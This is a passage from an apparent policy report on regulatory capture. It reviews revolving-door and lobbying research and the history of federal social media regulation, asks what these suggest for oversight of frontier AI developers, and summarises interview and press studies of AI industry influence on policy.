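Newer studies look more broadly at movement between government and industry. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Logan Emery and Mara Faccio found little evidence that officials trade favours for jobs, but according to ProMarket they estimated that companies' hiring of former regulators raises the cost of government contracts by $30 billion. In *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Eckstein, Granov and Shillo describe their study of 6,430 directors and executives of S&P 500 companies. They found 495 who had worked in government, many of them from the military and the Federal Reserve and few or none from the Federal Trade Commission. Only 128 of the 495 had gone to work in the sector they dealt with as officials. Counts like these don't show whether anyone made a biased decision, but they are a reason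 to doubt that a single figure or rule could suit every agency.

### Bank examiners who take turns

American banks choose between a state and a national charter, so they have a say in who regulates them. A weak bank might choose the more lenient regulator, so comparing state-supervised banks with federally supervised ones reveals little about the supervisors. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners give the same state-chartered bank. Under a program Congress set up in 1994 to reduce red tape, the two take turns examining the bank, normally every 12 or 18 months, and rate it on the same scale from 1 (sound) to 5.

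This is close to an experiment because the calendar determines who examines the bank next, so the bank can't arrange to get the lenient examiner in a bad year. Over many banks and years, both groups of examiners should therefore see the same banks in about the same average health, as if a coin toss had assigned them. If one group still gives consistently worse ratings, the difference must come from the examiners.

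Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then reversed some of these downgrades on their next visit. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. In states whose examiners were especially lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed, and more could not repay the government money they received during the 2008 financial crisis.

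Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks. Local unemployment explained the most, which suggests that state examiners were reluctant to be strict when the local economy was weak. State agencies also had less money and fewer skilled staff. But the evidence on causes is weaker than the evidence on leniency itself, because it comes from comparing states that differ in many other ways. The alternation also applied only to banks rated 1 or 2, so it doesn't show how either group treats a bank already in serious trouble.

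If these explanations are right, the leniency was not capture, because an examiner who spares a bank to protect local jobs is putting one public interest ahead of another. The public still got weaker supervision and more failed banks.

### Comments on rules, and what lobbying returns

Before a federal agency issues a binding rule, it usually publishes a draft, invites written comments and then responds to them. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that they had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the comments. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, found a similar imbalance in more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the White House budget office. A rule was more likely to change when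 only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

Businesses may get their way because they bring better information. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes research by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters on 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules about toxic substances. Regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings. An agency has to answer detailed comments for its rule to survive in court. Some of the firms' comments will have corrected real mistakes, and counting comments and rule changes does not distinguish those corrections from concessions.

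Former insiders do not seem to have an edge at this stage. Dwidar and Thomas (2024), in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, used plagiarism-detection software on about 2,000 comments to measure how much of their wording appeared in final rules. Groups that employed former agency officials as lobbyists had no more of their wording adopted than other groups. The measure is narrow, since it would miss a lobbyist who persuaded an agency to delete a clause.

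Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, examined all federal energy legislation from the 2007–2008 Congress and the energy industry's lobbying on it. She estimated that lobbying spending changed a policy's chance of passing by only 0.05 percentage points on average, partly because opposing lobbies offset each other. She also estimated that the major energy firms still earned an average return of over 130 percent on their lobbying.

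Lobbying can earn a high return even if it barely changes a bill's chances, provided the stakes are large. Suppose a bill is worth $460 million to a firm, and the firm spends $100,000 on lobbying that raises the bill's chances by 0.05 percentage points. That increase is worth $230,000, so the firm's expected net gain is $130,000, a return of 130 percent, even though the lobbying almost certainly made no difference to whether the bill passed. High returns and heavy spending are therefore poor evidence that an industry controls policy.

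Lobbying can matter more in a close contest. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped US carbon emissions. They estimated how much each company's value depended on the bill by using a prediction market, where people bet on whether it would pass, and compared this with the company's lobbying. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, they concluded that lobbying cut the bill's chances from 55 to 42 percent, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. Companies that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that stood to gain. The study covers only one bill, and its estimate depends on a model of how lobbying contests work.

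### Why causation is so hard to prove

Companies choose which rules to lobby on, and that alone can create a false link between lobbying and success. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposed rules, officials already doubt half. They will weaken 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest, whether or not companies lobby. If companies lobby only on the doubtful half, a researcher will find that lobbied rules are four times as likely to be weakened, although the lobbying achieved nothing. Conversely, if companies lobby hardest when they are about to lose, effective lobbying can look useless.

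It is often hard to tell from these studies whether lobbying or campaigning changed the outcome. Michelle Lowry and Ekaterina Volkova report that companies under investigation are more likely to lobby when large penalties are at stake, and that those that lobby often get more lenient outcomes. But companies with a decent defence might also be more likely to think lobbying worthwhile, so this pattern does not by itself establish that the lobbying worked. Devin Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* raises a similar possibility about public pressure campaigns, which groups may launch where they already expect to succeed.

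Statistical studies may also miss an industry's biggest victories. If companies persuade an agency to drop the four most expensive of ten planned rules before it publishes any of them, and the other six go through unchanged, a study of public comments will find that industry had no influence. Kang acknowledges a similar limitation in her own work, noting that the mere presence of interest groups in Washington might keep some policies off the congressional agenda.

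Politics inside government is another possible cause of delay. Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Personnel is Policy* that rules take longer and face more court challenges when the career official in charge has different politics from the president. Agency leaders often assign important rules to such officials anyway for their expertise. Someone who saw only the delay might wrongly attribute it to industry influence.

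Almost none of these studies can measure harm to the public, the other half of capture. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators (2017)* reports that financial firms' shares rose 0.6 percent relative to their industry on days when they announced the hire of a former regulator. Investors evidently expected the firms to benefit, but the benefit could come from softer treatment or from the new executive keeping the firm within the law. The bank study comes closest to an independent standard, because more banks should fail later if examiners overlook problems. Meng and Rode could estimate a cost to society only because economists have put a price on the harm from carbon emissions, and there is no agreed price for the risk from a frontier AI model.

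### What carries over to frontier AI

The findings about information probably apply even more strongly to frontier AI. University chemists can test industrial solvents themselves, but the developer of a frontier model is the first, and sometimes the only, party to know much of what matters about it. Detailed comments on a proposed test will therefore come largely from a handful of companies and a small community of outside researchers. The findings apply less strongly in one respect. Much of the work of CAISI, the federal testing centre, is voluntary guidance, so it has less reason than the Environmental Protection Agency to fear a lawsuit if it ignores a comment.

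The bank study's explanations seem to apply to AI better than its main result, that federal examiners were tougher than state ones. Federal examiners seem to have been tougher because they had more resources and less at stake in the local economy. In AI, federal officials are the ones who worry most about the industry's place in the national economy and about losing ground to China, which puts them in something like the position of a state examiner in a town with high unemployment. Such worries can make regulators lenient even without lobbying. The study may therefore not support the argument that federal law should displace state AI laws because federal overseers are tougher.

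It is less clear whether an AI evaluator would behave more like a patent examiner or an SEC lawyer. Developers want to hire people who are good at finding dangerous flaws in models, and evaluators can show that skill by being thorough, which favours the SEC pattern. However, as with patents, an evaluator's likely next employer is the company whose model they are testing. Much may depend on whether the job is technical testing, which rewards skill, or a discretionary decision about whether a model may be released, which would be worth a great deal to the developer. CAISI has no power to make that decision today, so the patent result is mainly a warning about how to design a future licensing body.

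Private-sector pay should make these incentives stronger in AI than in most of the industries studied. In the model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues use, officials do more to protect their job prospects outside government when private salaries are higher and offers more likely, and both conditions hold in AI. A one-year limit on contacting former colleagues would do little to weaken these incentives, since officials could still take the job.

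The finding by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues about the value of personal connections should apply to AI almost unchanged, because they studied Congress rather than any one industry. In September 2026 the Revolving Door Project (2026), a watchdog group, counted more than 100 former senior Biden officials at AI companies, even though Democrats no longer held the White House. If connections lose value when the boss leaves office, the companies probably hired these officials for their expertise, or in case Democrats won the next presidential election.

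We can learn little about AI from Kang's 130 percent return, but her reasoning applies. If a liability clause were worth $10 billion to a developer, a shift of 0.05 percentage points in its chances would be worth $5 million, so large lobbying budgets make sense even for a company that expects to change the odds very little. An industry with few firms also has less trouble with free riders, since each firm gets a larger share of the gains from lobbying. And if Meng and Rode's result holds more generally, developers will find it easier to block a bill that would hurt them than to pass one that would help.

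The methods used in these studies are hard to apply to AI oversight. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect favouritism because each examiner dealt with many firms and went to work for only one. An AI evaluator might see all five or six leading developers as possible employers and go a little easy on each, which would leave researchers without a firm for comparison.

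## The record of federal regulation of social media platforms

People who doubt that the federal government can oversee AI developers often cite social media as the precedent. The comparison is natural because Meta and Google are prominent in both industries and deal with the same committees and agencies. Congress has passed few laws aimed at platforms in the two decades since Facebook appeared, and the companies lobbied throughout. But the lobbying may not have caused the inaction, and in some episodes other people were more responsible for it.

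### Two laws from the 1990s

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. CompuServe, a rival that did not moderate, had won a similar case four years earlier. The two rulings gave companies a legal reason not to moderate. Congress removed that reason in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Section 230 also protects services that take material down in good faith.

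If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that a service keeps this protection even if it is slow to remove a post after receiving complaints. The protection does not cover federal crimes, copyright claims or, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. It also does not cover material that the company itself helped to create, which matters a good deal for AI.

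Social media companies could not have lobbied for Section 230, because they barely existed when it passed in 1996. Older online services wanted it, but its sponsors, Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, were also trying to solve a real problem. Congress has changed the section little since then, which is harder to explain. The platforms certainly defended it. But the two parties, which both thought the law was bad, also disagreed on how to amend it, because Democrats mostly wanted platforms to remove more harmful material and Republicans mostly wanted them to remove less.

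The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. Edward Markey, then a congressman, had wanted the law to cover older teenagers too. Online businesses objected, and so did civil liberties groups, who feared that teenagers would lose private access to information about topics like contraception. The coalition resembled Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, except that it formed to narrow a rule rather than to support one.

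COPPA applies only to services that are directed at children or actually know that they have child users, as Brookings' *Congress should make children's privacy the on-ramp to a national privacy law* (2026) explains. A company therefore faces less legal risk if it doesn't learn its users' ages. In 2022 the FTC alleged that Epic Games avoided learning Fortnite players' ages while denying that the game was aimed at children. Epic agreed to pay $520 million to resolve this and other complaints. Brookings doubts that such cases, brought against one firm at a time, change the incentives of an industry that earned an estimated $11 billion from advertising to American minors in 2022.

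The FTC has updated its COPPA rule twice. In 2013 it extended the rule to photos, location and the identifiers that track a device across websites, and in 2025 it tightened the consent companies need before sharing children's data with advertisers. Regardless of any industry influence on the agency, it could not raise the age limit or change the knowledge test, because Congress had written both into the statute. Industry influence may be part of the reason Congress left them unchanged for so long.

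### Facebook and the Federal Trade Commission

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of sharing information that it had told users they could keep private. The settlement, which became final in August 2012, forbade further deception, required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings, and provided for outside assessments every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid no fine. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for deception until the company breaks an order.

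Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, got its Facebook data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends, and it later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Facebook learned of the problem in 2015, but its scale did not become public until March 2018. Between those dates, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which Facebook had hired to do the privacy assessments the FTC required, told the agency that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. An audit requirement for AI developers could fail similarly if developers choose and pay their own auditors.

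On July 24, 2019, the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order. This was about 9 percent of the company's 2018 revenue and far more than any earlier privacy penalty. Facebook also had to create a privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally.

The three Republican commissioners voted for the settlement and the two Democrats, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, voted against it. Chopra objected that it did not change the advertising business that gave Facebook its reason to collect so much data. Both dissenters criticised how broadly it released the company and its executives from claims over past conduct. Slaughter would have sued Facebook and Zuckerberg.

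The majority answered that a judge would probably have awarded less after years of litigation, and that the FTC had no authority to set general limits on data collection. The agency's weak powers explain much of the outcome. In 2019 it had about 40 people working on privacy for the whole economy, under a statute from 1914. Weak powers explain the release less well, because the commissioners could have refused to grant it, although Facebook might then have refused to settle. There is no public evidence that lobbying influenced any of the three votes. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order as well. If that accusation is right, the $5 billion penalty did little to deter the company.

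### Why there is no general privacy law

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closer to passing than any other general privacy bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but it never reached the floor. Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022) listed obstacles that had held up such a law for years, including criticism from tech companies, disagreements between the House and Senate, and disputes over the preemption of state law.

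Preemption stopped the 2022 bill. The bill would have overridden parts of California's privacy law, and Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation* describes how California officials lobbied intensely against it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, declined to bring it to a vote. The most effective lobbyists were therefore state officials defending rules they considered stricter, which is nearly the opposite of capture. Companies contributed indirectly, because their long-standing demand for a single national standard helped make preemption part of any deal.

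The next attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, collapsed for several reasons. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, writes that the bill's Republican sponsor, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, dropped a civil rights provision to satisfy members of her own party and so lost the support of Democrats and advocacy groups. Senator Ted Cruz opposed letting individuals sue companies, and House Republican leaders reportedly warned McMorris Rodgers not to bring the bill to committee.

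In 2019, Kerry classed preemption and private lawsuits as "endgame" issues, for which drafters have plenty of templates and the remaining choice is political. Companies stand to lose a lot from private lawsuits, so Cruz's position suited them. But many Republicans dislike such lawsuits in every industry, and Cruz would probably have voted the same way even if no technology company had employed a lobbyist.

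The text of the latest bill is better evidence of industry influence. The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans released in April 2026, would broadly preempt state law and give individuals no right to sue. It would let companies collect any data relevant to the purposes they disclose, which in practice are those listed in a privacy policy that few people read. Kerry notes that the draft follows a template now found in 19 state laws, beginning with Virginia's in 2021. Reuters reported that year that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill. If so, some of Amazon's preferences may have reached Congress through state legislatures, without anyone needing to lobby for them again in Washington.

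Representative Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Republicans of overriding state protections "at the behest of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. A House subcommittee then split along party lines over the bill in June (StateScoop, 2026). Pallone may be right, but the drafters also had an ordinary reason to copy the states, since businesses and state officials already know how the template works.

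### The Kids Online Safety Act

In the autumn of 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave Congress and the press thousands of internal documents, including company research finding that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022. Its main provision is a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, depression and compulsive use. The duty targets design features like endless scrolling.

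The Senate passed KOSA by 91 to 3 on July 30, 2024, as part of a package that also updated COPPA. The House never voted on it. Speaker Mike Johnson called it "very problematic," and he and Majority Leader Steve Scalise objected to its possible effects on speech, according to The Verge Today's *Kosa kids online safety house package*.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, campaigned against the bill, but Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which often criticise the same companies, opposed the bill because they expected platforms to protect themselves by hiding lawful material from teenagers.

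Courts have taken such concerns seriously. Brookings reports that a federal court blocked Arkansas's age-verification law for social media in 2025. In March 2026 an appeals court kept several parts of California's design code for children on hold because they were probably too vague to enforce, but it let other parts proceed. The Supreme Court, however, upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The industry, through NetChoice, brought the California and Arkansas cases and so helped create the legal doubts that legislators now cite, but judges made the rulings. Johnson's objection could have been sincere and also have benefited Meta greatly, and the public record doesn't show which consideration decided the matter.

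On June 29, 2026, the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117, 11 votes more than it needed under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The package includes a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Platforms would instead have to maintain "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms, including sexual exploitation, threats of violence, drugs and gambling, but not eating disorders or depression. In Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), an industry source said that companies are more used to working under a "reasonable" standard.

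The House text is therefore closer to what industry wanted than the Senate's. But other changes in the last week of negotiation went against the companies. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the sponsors agreed to let states keep stricter laws. They also deleted language under which platforms' policies would have taken technical feasibility into account. NetChoice still called the bill unconstitutional. If the industry firmly controlled the House, it would presumably have won a more favorable text or blocked the bill, as it may have done in 2024.

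The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA again on August 5, 2026, with the duty of care intact. The bill was then four and a half years old and, according to K-12 Dive, had 76 Senate cosponsors. The White House had offered to support it in exchange for preemption of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). This offer gave opponents of preemption a reason to distrust a bill about children. White House officials were themselves divided over how many AI laws to override, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).

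In November senators were pursuing a narrower measure that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that they had put it into an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

### Where the federal government did act

Congress can regulate platforms quickly when a harm is specific and almost nobody defends it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It passed the Senate without objection and the House by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces this requirement and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

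The criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process, so there has been little time to judge the FTC's enforcement. Some civil liberties groups expect platforms to remove lawful images too, because 48 hours leaves little time to check a complaint. Because Meta, Snap and other companies supported the law, its passage shows that Congress can legislate on technology but provides little evidence of whether it can do so against determined opposition from the industry.

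In April 2024, Congress passed a law giving TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025 to sell the app's American business or lose access to US app stores and hosting services. The House had passed an earlier version eight days after its introduction, even though TikTok lobbied hard and prompted its users to call their representatives. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. Fear of Chinese access to Americans' data had overcome the usual obstacles to regulating platforms in Congress and in court.

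On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then extended the pause several times, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was already well under way. A deal closed on January 22, 2026, a year after the law's deadline, and left ByteDance with just under 20 percent of a new American company.

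Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but changed his mind in March 2024, soon after he met Jeff Yass, a Republican donor whose firm held a large stake in ByteDance. Trump said that they had not discussed TikTok. Donor influence is one of several possible explanations. Trump later credited the app with helping him win young voters, and he also had a wider negotiation with China to consider. No one stopped him from setting aside a deadline that Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld.

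The antitrust case against Meta is evidence against capture. In December 2020, during Trump's first term, the FTC sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had allowed in 2012 and 2014. The Biden administration continued the case. Zuckerberg courted Trump after the 2024 election and sought a settlement. The Wall Street Journal reported that he offered $450 million and later about $1 billion, while the FTC wanted at least $18 billion. The FTC still went to trial in April 2025.

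Meta won the case on November 18, 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta currently held a monopoly and had failed to do so, because TikTok and YouTube now competed with Facebook and Instagram for the same users. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The lobbying failed, but the government still lost in court, partly because the market had changed in the years since the purchases, which shows that an independent agency with adequate legal authority can still be too slow.

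Juries have recently imposed consequences that federal agencies did not. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child, and awarded her $6 million. The jury found that the companies had designed their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). This claim avoids Section 230 because it targets the feed the company designs rather than the posts users write. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

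Meta takes in $6 million in less than half an hour, but thousands of people have brought similar claims, and 2,000 awards of that size would total $12 billion. Meta also lost a child-safety case that New Mexico brought under state law. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the industry's influence, links these defeats to the $20 million that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent on federal lobbying between January and March. But the Los Angeles verdict came six days before the quarter ended, so the companies must have spent most of that money before they lost.

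The verdicts give companies a new reason to want a federal law, provided it replaces the claims they are losing. Senator Maria Cantwell said that the House's KIDS Act would let companies get such cases thrown out. Pallone replied that the bill is "a floor, not the ceiling" and leaves states free to impose a duty of care. They disagree about a few lines of preemption language, which could matter more to Meta than the rest of the bill.

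### The argument from social media to AI

The argument that AI oversight will go the same way has four premises:

1. Social media harmed the public in ways that federal rules could have reduced.
2. The federal government mostly failed to make or enforce such rules.
3. The companies' influence was a main cause of that failure.
4. AI developers have similar influence over the same institutions.

It concludes that industry influence will keep federal oversight of AI weak.

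The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would reject the first premise. It calls the light regulation of the mid-1990s a "winning policy formula" and wants Congress to repeat it for AI. American internet companies grew enormously under that policy, but this doesn't show that a privacy law would have stopped them. The Cambridge Analytica case is a fairly clear example of a harm that better rules could have reduced. The evidence on mental health is more mixed. According to Brookings, a 2023 surgeon general's advisory found real effects that vary among young people. The second premise is mostly true, though the TAKE IT DOWN Act is a narrow exception and the TikTok law is a broader one that the president enforced late.

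The third premise is the weakest. California officials blocked the 2022 privacy bill, a judge rejected the antitrust case on its merits, and the FTC lacked the power to do much of what its critics wanted. Industry influence is a more plausible cause of KOSA's failure in 2024 and of the wording of the SECURE Data Act. It may also help explain why negotiations so often break down over provisions that would let people sue. But in each of these cases, the companies had allies with their own reasons for taking the same side.

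Even without the third premise, there are grounds to expect weak oversight of AI, because disputes over preemption, disagreements between the chambers and agencies' thin legal authority would hold back an AI law too. But without that premise, the claim that industry capture is to blame fails, and so does the hope that limits on lobbying would be enough to fix the problem. Even if Congress had banned every technology lobbyist in 2022, for example, Pelosi would still have faced pressure from California.

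### How far AI resembles social media

The fourth premise depends on how similar the two industries are. AI developers have asked for regulation, as social media companies did before them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a federal licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023. Zuckerberg called for new rules on privacy and harmful content in a newspaper article in March 2019, and Facebook later ran advertisements asking Congress to update internet regulation. Neither the article nor the advertisements led to a general privacy law. A company's request for rules in principle is poor evidence of what it will accept in a particular bill.

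AI developers cannot count on the broad legal protection that platforms had for more than two decades before plaintiffs found a way around it. Section 230 protects a company from liability for what other people provide, but a chatbot composes its own answers. Cox and Wyden have both said that their law does not protect generative AI. The question is still open, because a developer might argue that a model which summarises a web page is only passing on someone else's information. Still, developers are exposed to liability without a new statute. This gives them the same reason to seek a federal law limiting their liability that the verdicts have given Meta.

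National security concerns could lead officials either to restrict frontier AI developers or to protect them. The TikTok law suggests that Congress will act fast, and judges will defer, when legislators see a foreign threat. Officials who fear that a model could help with cyberattacks have a similar reason to act, and the Commerce Department did so against Anthropic in June 2026. But the leading frontier developers are American, whereas TikTok's owner was Chinese, so the same rivalry with China that hurt TikTok gives officials a reason to protect them. TikTok's reprieve also shows that policy made in the name of national security can depend heavily on what one president wants.

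States have legislated much earlier on AI. California passed its general privacy law in 2018, 14 years after Facebook began. It passed its frontier AI law in 2025, less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and New York and Illinois have followed. This could help federal legislators, who now have state laws to copy. But the federal privacy bills became harder to pass as more states had laws to defend. Kerry counts 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws and expects more legislators than in 2022 to resist giving up their constituents' protections.

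The industries are otherwise very similar. A few firms dominate both, and Meta and Google bring to AI the lobbyists and congressional contacts they acquired in earlier fights. In both industries, companies know more about their products' risks than the government does. Congress needed a whistleblower to learn what Facebook had found out about Instagram, and federal officials still have no general right to see a frontier developer's internal test results. The new state disclosure laws narrow this gap a little, whereas no comparable law covered Instagram when Facebook did its research.

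Both industries also operate under statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart take their term "regulatory debt" from software, where programmers use "technical debt" to describe quick fixes that make later work harder. The debt compounds because each new feature has to fit around earlier shortcuts. In their view, something similar has happened in technology policy. Developers train AI models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, and people reach the models through search engines, browsers and app stores, but Congress never set proper rules for those markets. A law that only required frontier developers to test their models would leave those gaps, including the lack of rules on personal data.

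Ramzanali and Lenhart would therefore have Congress rebuild the whole structure, with a new expert agency responsible for safety testing, competition and data protection. Their diagnosis fits the record well, since COPPA's knowledge test and the FTC's inability to fine first offenders were still causing trouble decades after they were set. Their remedy is riskier, because a bill that covered data protection would reopen the disputes over preemption and private lawsuits that stopped the privacy bills. A testing requirement that might have passed by itself could then fail with it.

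## What interviews and press studies found about industry influence on AI policy

Comparing AI developers with social media companies can only suggest how AI developers might influence federal policy. To learn how they actually do it, researchers have interviewed policy experts, classified news reports, and analysed what companies tell the government in public. They have learned a fair amount about the methods companies use but much less about whether those methods work.

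### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four with people at European or British organisations. The researchers found interviewees through their employers, lists of AI experts, web searches and personal referrals, and tried to include a range of political views.

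Excluding people who worked for model developers kept companies from describing their own conduct favorably, but it also left out the people who know what the companies intended. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires intent, which outsiders can usually only infer.

Wei and colleagues showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence, asked which ones mattered most in AI policy, and invited them to add others. Two of the researchers separately sorted the statements into categories, and the other two settled the few disagreements. Six channels came up most often.

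| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider | Telling officials that regulation could lose the US an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade groups make their case to officials directly | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence researchers, who then influence officials | Giving university labs computing power, which steers them towards research useful to the company |
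| Information management | 9 | Companies choose what to reveal about their products | OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials give more weight to people they look up to | Politicians echoing an executive in order to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage | Paying for sponsored articles |

Agenda-setting may have come first partly because the category is so broad. Wei and colleagues also included in it workshops on which risks matter, voluntary safety policies that become the starting point for regulation, and the choice of what to measure. The former congressional staffer complained that companies like to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. But officials need technical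 details to write a rule that works, so it can be hard to tell whether a company is helping or distracting them.

The same staffer said that companies can support researchers who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. This kind of influence over academics can be hard to detect because the researchers believe what they say, but officials may still hear one side of a debate more often.

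The counts measure how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how much it changed policy. Agenda-setting and advocacy differ by only two interviews. The GPT-4 and "cool tech CEO" examples came from people at European think tanks, so some of the evidence is not about Washington. Not all interviewees saw the press as friendly to the industry, and both congressional interviewees said that news outlets could be "super anti-tech".

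Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture at the time, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. A majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of them were sceptical. One thought that developers were not yet trying to do this because they had not turned their models into successful products, though the leading companies have since done so. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars.

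Interviewees also disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. A policy analyst thought that some might sincerely put public health and safety first. The former staffer suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. Both explanations could be right, even for the same company.

No interviewee suggested that companies were trying to change the structure of government oversight, which Wei and colleagues define to include preempting state law with weaker federal law. A year later, OpenAI, Google and Meta were all asking the White House for preemption. The interviews therefore describe early 2024, and Wei and colleagues warned that companies' methods might change as rules took effect.

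Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample was not random and that they set aside ways industry influence might benefit the public. The counts are harder to interpret because people who have just seen a list of ways to influence policy will probably name several. The interviews are good evidence that informed outsiders saw these methods in use, but much weaker evidence about which method works best. They offer little support for a claim that policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues caution against drawing that conclusion.

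### What press reports record

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for industry influence in news articles. They drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture from earlier research, news reports and ten months of weekly discussions among seven experts. Ten of the mechanisms concern public debate and research, such as exaggerating what AI can do or paying for academic work. Six involve evading the law. Four influence policy directly, including lobbying and political contributions, and four use a company's market position, for example to set technical standards. Three are conflicts of interest, such as officials owning a stake in a company they regulate.

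The researchers tested the list on 25 articles drawn at random from 100 they had collected on regulation and capture. They then applied it to 75 Reuters articles, drawn from 181 relevant ones that they had narrowed down from 24,629 search results. The 75 articles came from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, which covered international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

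They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in their own collection and 170 in the Reuters articles. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common categories were influence on public debate and research, which appeared in 55 articles, and evasion of the law. The first category's frequency is less striking because it contains more than a third of the mechanisms on the list.

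The researchers also found an argument that served to justify capture in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of all articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent. Appeals to the national interest came third, and 12 percent of articles contained arguments about competitiveness.

These figures depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from their own collection but 3 percent of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. Most lobbying happens in private, so a reporter covering a summit may learn nothing about it, whereas a speech about red tape is easy to quote. The average number of mechanisms in a Reuters article rose from about two to about three in early 2025, but this could reflect changes in the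 news, in how Reuters covered it, or in what companies did.

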